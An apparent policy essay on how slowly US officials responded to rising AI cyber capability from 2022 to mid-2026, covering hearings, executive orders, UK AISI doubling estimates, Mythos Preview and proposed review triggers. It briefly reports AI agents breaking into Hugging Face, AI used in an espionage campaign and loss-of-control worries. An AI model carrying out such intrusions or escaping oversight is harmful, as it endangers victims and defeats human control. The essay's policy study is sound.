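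Congress heard 18 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. During the 2023–24 Congress, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, arranged three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Committee reports from that Congress mentioned AI 136 times, 84% more than in the previous one, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Across 75 countries and territories, the number of legislative sessions that mentioned AI rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

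The voluntary commitments, Executive Order 14110 and the two safety institutes came before the cyber danger they were partly meant to address. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes UK AISI as saying in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". Officials were reacting to the huge popularity of ChatGPT, released eleven months before the order, and to what experts expected of later products.

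Much of the discussion of AI in Congress had little to do with national security. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes. The discussion also led to few laws. Congress passed four of the 221 AI bills its members proposed in 2024.

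### Falling behind, January 2025 to March 2026

The counts stayed high after Trump returned to office. Congress heard 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, and Stanford HAI found 58 federal regulations related to AI, almost the same as the 59 of the year before. But the regulations of 2025 included the order that replaced Biden's policy and another that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Anyone who relied on the totals would miss the change of direction. (Later totals may be unreliable for a different reason. The index finds federal regulations by searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which Trump told agencies in September 2026 to replace in most official documents.)

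Congress also heard more from industry, which supplied 37% of witnesses in the Congress that began in 2025, up from 13% in 2017–18. The share of academics fell from 26% to 15%. Companies know the most about new models, so this may have made the testimony better informed, but it also left less room for people who could contradict them.

At UK AISI's doubling rate, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete grew about ninefold in these fifteen months, while CAISI's annual allocation stayed at $10 million.

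Some legislators were worried about advanced AI, but they were probably a small minority. At a House hearing in June 2025, members asked about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and whether a state might lose control of it. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. *What Washington Says About AGI*, from January 2026, used Claude to search for every member's public statements on AI and another model to score them. It found about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) seriously, and 151 with no substantial statements on AI at all. Several of the 20 were mainly concerned about losing a race to China. The author calls the scores noisy, and a member may take an interest without saying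 so publicly, but the count would have to be far too low for these members to be more than a small minority.

Many members of Congress were more interested in harms their constituents could already see. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* predicted that Congress would concentrate on chatbots, children and jobs. This is reasonable for an elected body, since a child harmed by a chatbot is a present problem. But it means we can't infer much about Congress's attention to cyberattacks or pathogens from how much attention it gives AI overall.

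The slump in official attention was mainly in Washington, and officials elsewhere did more. UK AISI kept testing models and published its first report on capability trends. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states the aim of understanding these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill on 29 September 2024, commissioned a report from experts, and signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. No disaster forced California or the EU to act.

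### The jump, April to July 2026

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. By 5 May, CAISI had agreements to test models from three more developers. CGTN named Mythos as the immediate catalyst for this "policy shift". Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. Over the next four weeks, the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

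Congress discussed AI more than it acted on it. According to an article posted by Representative Min's office, House members at a quiet meeting on AI voiced concern about Mythos, and Representative Maxwell Frost said he had no faith in Congress to set common-sense guardrails. Representative Eric Burlison opened the same meeting by praising the industry and later asked how districts could attract AI firms.

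The executive order, the export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 all came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July, so they were not responses to that attack. The framework for early access is dated ten days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, but the June order had already set the deadline, so the attack cannot explain why officials finished it then.

### How late was the order?

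On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated at launch as "High" risk in cybersecurity on its own scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents this as a precaution, not a firm finding. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 117 days after the release. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would have grown by about 75% in that time. The framework took 176 days from the release, by which time the length would have more than doubled.

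Other starting points give very different answers.

| Starting point | Days to the order | Doublings to the order | Doublings to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 62 at most | under 0.5 | under 0.9 |
| OpenAI treats a launch as "High" in cyber, 5 February 2026 | 117 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign, 13 November 2025 | 201 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
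| First model completes an expert-level UK AISI cyber task, April 2025 | about 410 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, 20 January 2025 | 498 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The White House responded quickly if the count starts from Mythos, but that measures its speed once it was alarmed. Counting from the revocation shows how long the country went without a presidential policy on access to new models, during which task length would have grown elevenfold. April 2025 seems too early a start, because passing one hard exercise does not make a model a practical threat. The February date is probably the fairest, since a developer had publicly applied a danger level that it had defined in advance.

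With the eight-month doubling time that UK AISI estimated in November 2025, 117 days is only about half a doubling. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out between February and June and were well above the trend, so capability probably grew by more than that over the period.

Technical staff in the US and UK governments may have been close to keeping pace with capabilities while the people with power to change policy were not. CAISI had had a testing agreement with OpenAI since August 2024, so its staff could have examined GPT-5.3-Codex before anyone in the White House took an interest. UK AISI says its 4.7-month estimate was internal in February, and it published the estimate only in May.

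### Did a demonstration take the place of a disaster?

Mythos Preview affected policy without hurting anyone, which counts against the idea that governments respond only to disasters. A follower of Birkland could reply that the announcement was a focusing event because it suddenly revealed a possible future harm. That fits his definition, but it makes the theory hard to test, since some striking event precedes almost any change. Comparing February with April is more useful, because in both months a developer warned that a model might be dangerous in cyber operations. OpenAI's warning in February was a classification in a technical document for a product that it released anyway. In April, Anthropic withheld its model from all but selected partners, and only this got a visible response.

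The models may have differed in capability as well as in publicity, so publicity may not be the whole explanation. Kingdon's theory helps explain the rest. Anthropic's scheme of giving defenders the model first was a ready-made proposal that the White House could copy. Officials also had to decide quickly whether to let the company expand the scheme, whereas in February no one was asking the White House for a decision.

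Official attention therefore depends partly on developers, who choose when to raise an alarm and how strongly. A company may exaggerate a risk to advertise its product. Developers may also learn from Anthropic's experience to keep quiet. About two months after Anthropic raised the alarm over Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department's letter forced the company to switch off two newer models.

The 2025 espionage campaign is hard to reconcile with any theory that incidents drive official attention. The attack had real victims, and Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, which ought to have interested an administration focused on China. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. But eleven days after the disclosure, the White House launched a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and in December it issued an order against state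 AI laws, according to Stanford HAI's timeline of major policy events. Nothing public suggests that the campaign led to federal rules on access to models or on reporting misuse. Officials may have seen it as ordinary Chinese hacking with a new tool, and Anthropic had already shut the accounts. In the terms of the Swiss flood study, the campaign did not obviously expose a failure of existing policy.

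Loss of control returned to the federal agenda only after the July incidents. Mythos had not brought it back, and the June order covered only cyber capability. The executive branch responded no faster to the incidents than it had to Mythos, since the White House Accord came 70 days after OpenAI's admission and the Super Intelligence Force five days after that. Congress reacted sooner, with a bill to let officials shut down dangerous models in two days. Demonstrations and incidents both seem to draw attention to the danger they illustrate. If so, biological risk is the hardest to draw attention to safely, because a safe public demonstration is nearly impossible and an incident could be catastrophic.

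Attention can also fade or overshoot. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) shows that the number of witnesses at AI hearings surged in 2023 and fell in 2024. Most of Biden's policy was gone within months. The export controls of June 2026 look like an overshoot, since the government withdrew them after 18 days. Repeated alarms may also lose their effect. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* uses Covid-19 to discuss how a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, can weaken the effect of even a huge event. Representative Johnson raised a similar worry about AI, saying people might have become numb to the headlines.

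A stronger theoretical objection is that even a frightening accident would change little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build general AI in which a disaster costs everyone the same, whoever causes it. In simplified form, suppose the winner gets *V* and the loser gets *S*, and both bear an expected loss *pD*, where *p* is the probability of disaster and *D* is its cost. The advantage of winning is then (*V* − *pD*) − (*S* − *pD*) = *V* − *S*. The cost of disaster cancels out, so an accident that convinces both sides that *D* is larger gives neither a reason to slow down. If each side thinks it would build the system more safely than its rival, the accident may make them hurry. According to the paper, a severe accident could still help if it led governments to impose liability on whoever caused the harm.

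The result depends on the loser getting almost nothing and on *p* staying the same however fast the players go. Neither assumption fits the present industry well, because several developers earn large revenues without having the best model, and a company that slows down to test can reduce its own risk. The argument is more convincing for governments that believe a rival state would gain a decisive advantage. It also explains how the US government could take the danger more seriously in 2026 and still refuse to slow development.

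### Forecasts of a late awakening

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted much of this pattern in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to become "somber" around 2026 or 2027, after the first terrifying demonstrations of what AI could do, such as hacking critical systems by itself. He thought the government would be "incredibly late and hamfisted", then move very fast. He expected it to be running a national project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merged into it and trillions of dollars from Congress.

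His model was the response to Covid-19. In late February 2020 most American officials were still dismissing the virus, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress was spending more than 10% of national income on the response. He also cited the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the resulting committee gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, and the full American effort began in December 1941. The bomb is another case of a government acting on a capability that no one had yet used, though the government took more than two years to do so and a world war was under way.

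Aschenbrenner was right about the timing and roughly right about the trigger, and the June export controls fit his description of a clumsy response. But the response is far smaller than he predicted. The main House bill on CAISI would provide $20 million a year, the companies remain rivals, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies without building anything. A two-year scorecard of his *Situational Awareness* essays leaves the prediction of a government project open because national security involvement is growing and the deadline has not passed, which seems fair. His success so far also deserves some caution, since "somber" is vague and a two-year window is wide.

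His Covid comparison may mislead in one respect, because a dangerous AI capability can remain inside a developer for months. Officials could not ignore the virus once it was filling hospitals, and by then no company could hide or delay it. Governments that wait for an AI danger to become obvious could therefore wait longer than they did in 2020, unless something requires them to look for it.

### Remedies that need no crisis

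Governments could schedule reviews of the evidence. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 30 days for several cyber defence tasks and 60 days for the framework, but the White House set no later date for reviewing the threshold or the policy, though the unpublished framework may contain one. Annual reviews, the usual choice in government, would be too slow for cyber capability if the trend holds, because models would improve about sixfold between reviews. With quarterly reviews, they would improve by about 55% between reviews, which is small enough for officials to adjust a threshold before it became obsolete.

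S. 2604, a Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket, would create a Pentagon committee to follow progress towards artificial general intelligence and study what adversaries are doing, with an unclassified report due by 31 January 2027. Congress appears to have adopted a version of the idea in the defence authorisation act it passed in December 2025. If so, it is a modest exception to the slump in official attention during that period. But one report is a poor substitute for a series, and Congress could conveniently require the next one in the defence act, which it passes every year.

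Officials would respond sooner if reviews were triggered by capability thresholds instead of a fixed schedule. The EU has a crude version of this rule, which requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the computing threshold. A similar rule could use the developers' own danger levels. If OpenAI had been legally required to notify officials when it first classified a launch as "High", and officials had been required to reply within 30 days, the White House would have had to consider the problem by early March 2026. Such a rule would also protect companies from sudden overreaction, because officials would have chosen the range of responses in advance, with time to consult.

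Developers could evade such a rule by making their top categories harder to reach, so governments would need tests of their own. Those tests become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow suite on every attempt, even with the limit on tokens. If governments based a threshold on that suite, they could tell that a model had passed it but not by how much, so testers need money for the next set of tasks before models have solved the current one.

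Standing briefings would help decision-makers keep up with their own technical staff. Schumer's briefings and forums were a serious effort, but they ended with that Congress, and Raw Story still found most members "clueless" about AI after Mythos appeared. A regular classified briefing from CAISI and the NSA to the same committees would take few resources and would survive a change of leaders if Congress wrote it into law. It should also include reassuring results, so that members can tell an unusual warning from a routine one. Regular briefings tend to become a formality when no decision follows them, which is a reason to hold each one shortly before a scheduled review of the threshold.

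Opponents of early regulation are right that rules made in calm periods can aim at the wrong danger. In 2023, for example, the Biden administration chose thresholds of computing power that a more efficient developer could avoid. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, uses the history of the internet to argue for acting early, because early design choices are hard to undo and policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". Lawmakers could respond to both concerns by passing a law early and making revision routine. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA worked this way, and the main revisions loosened them.
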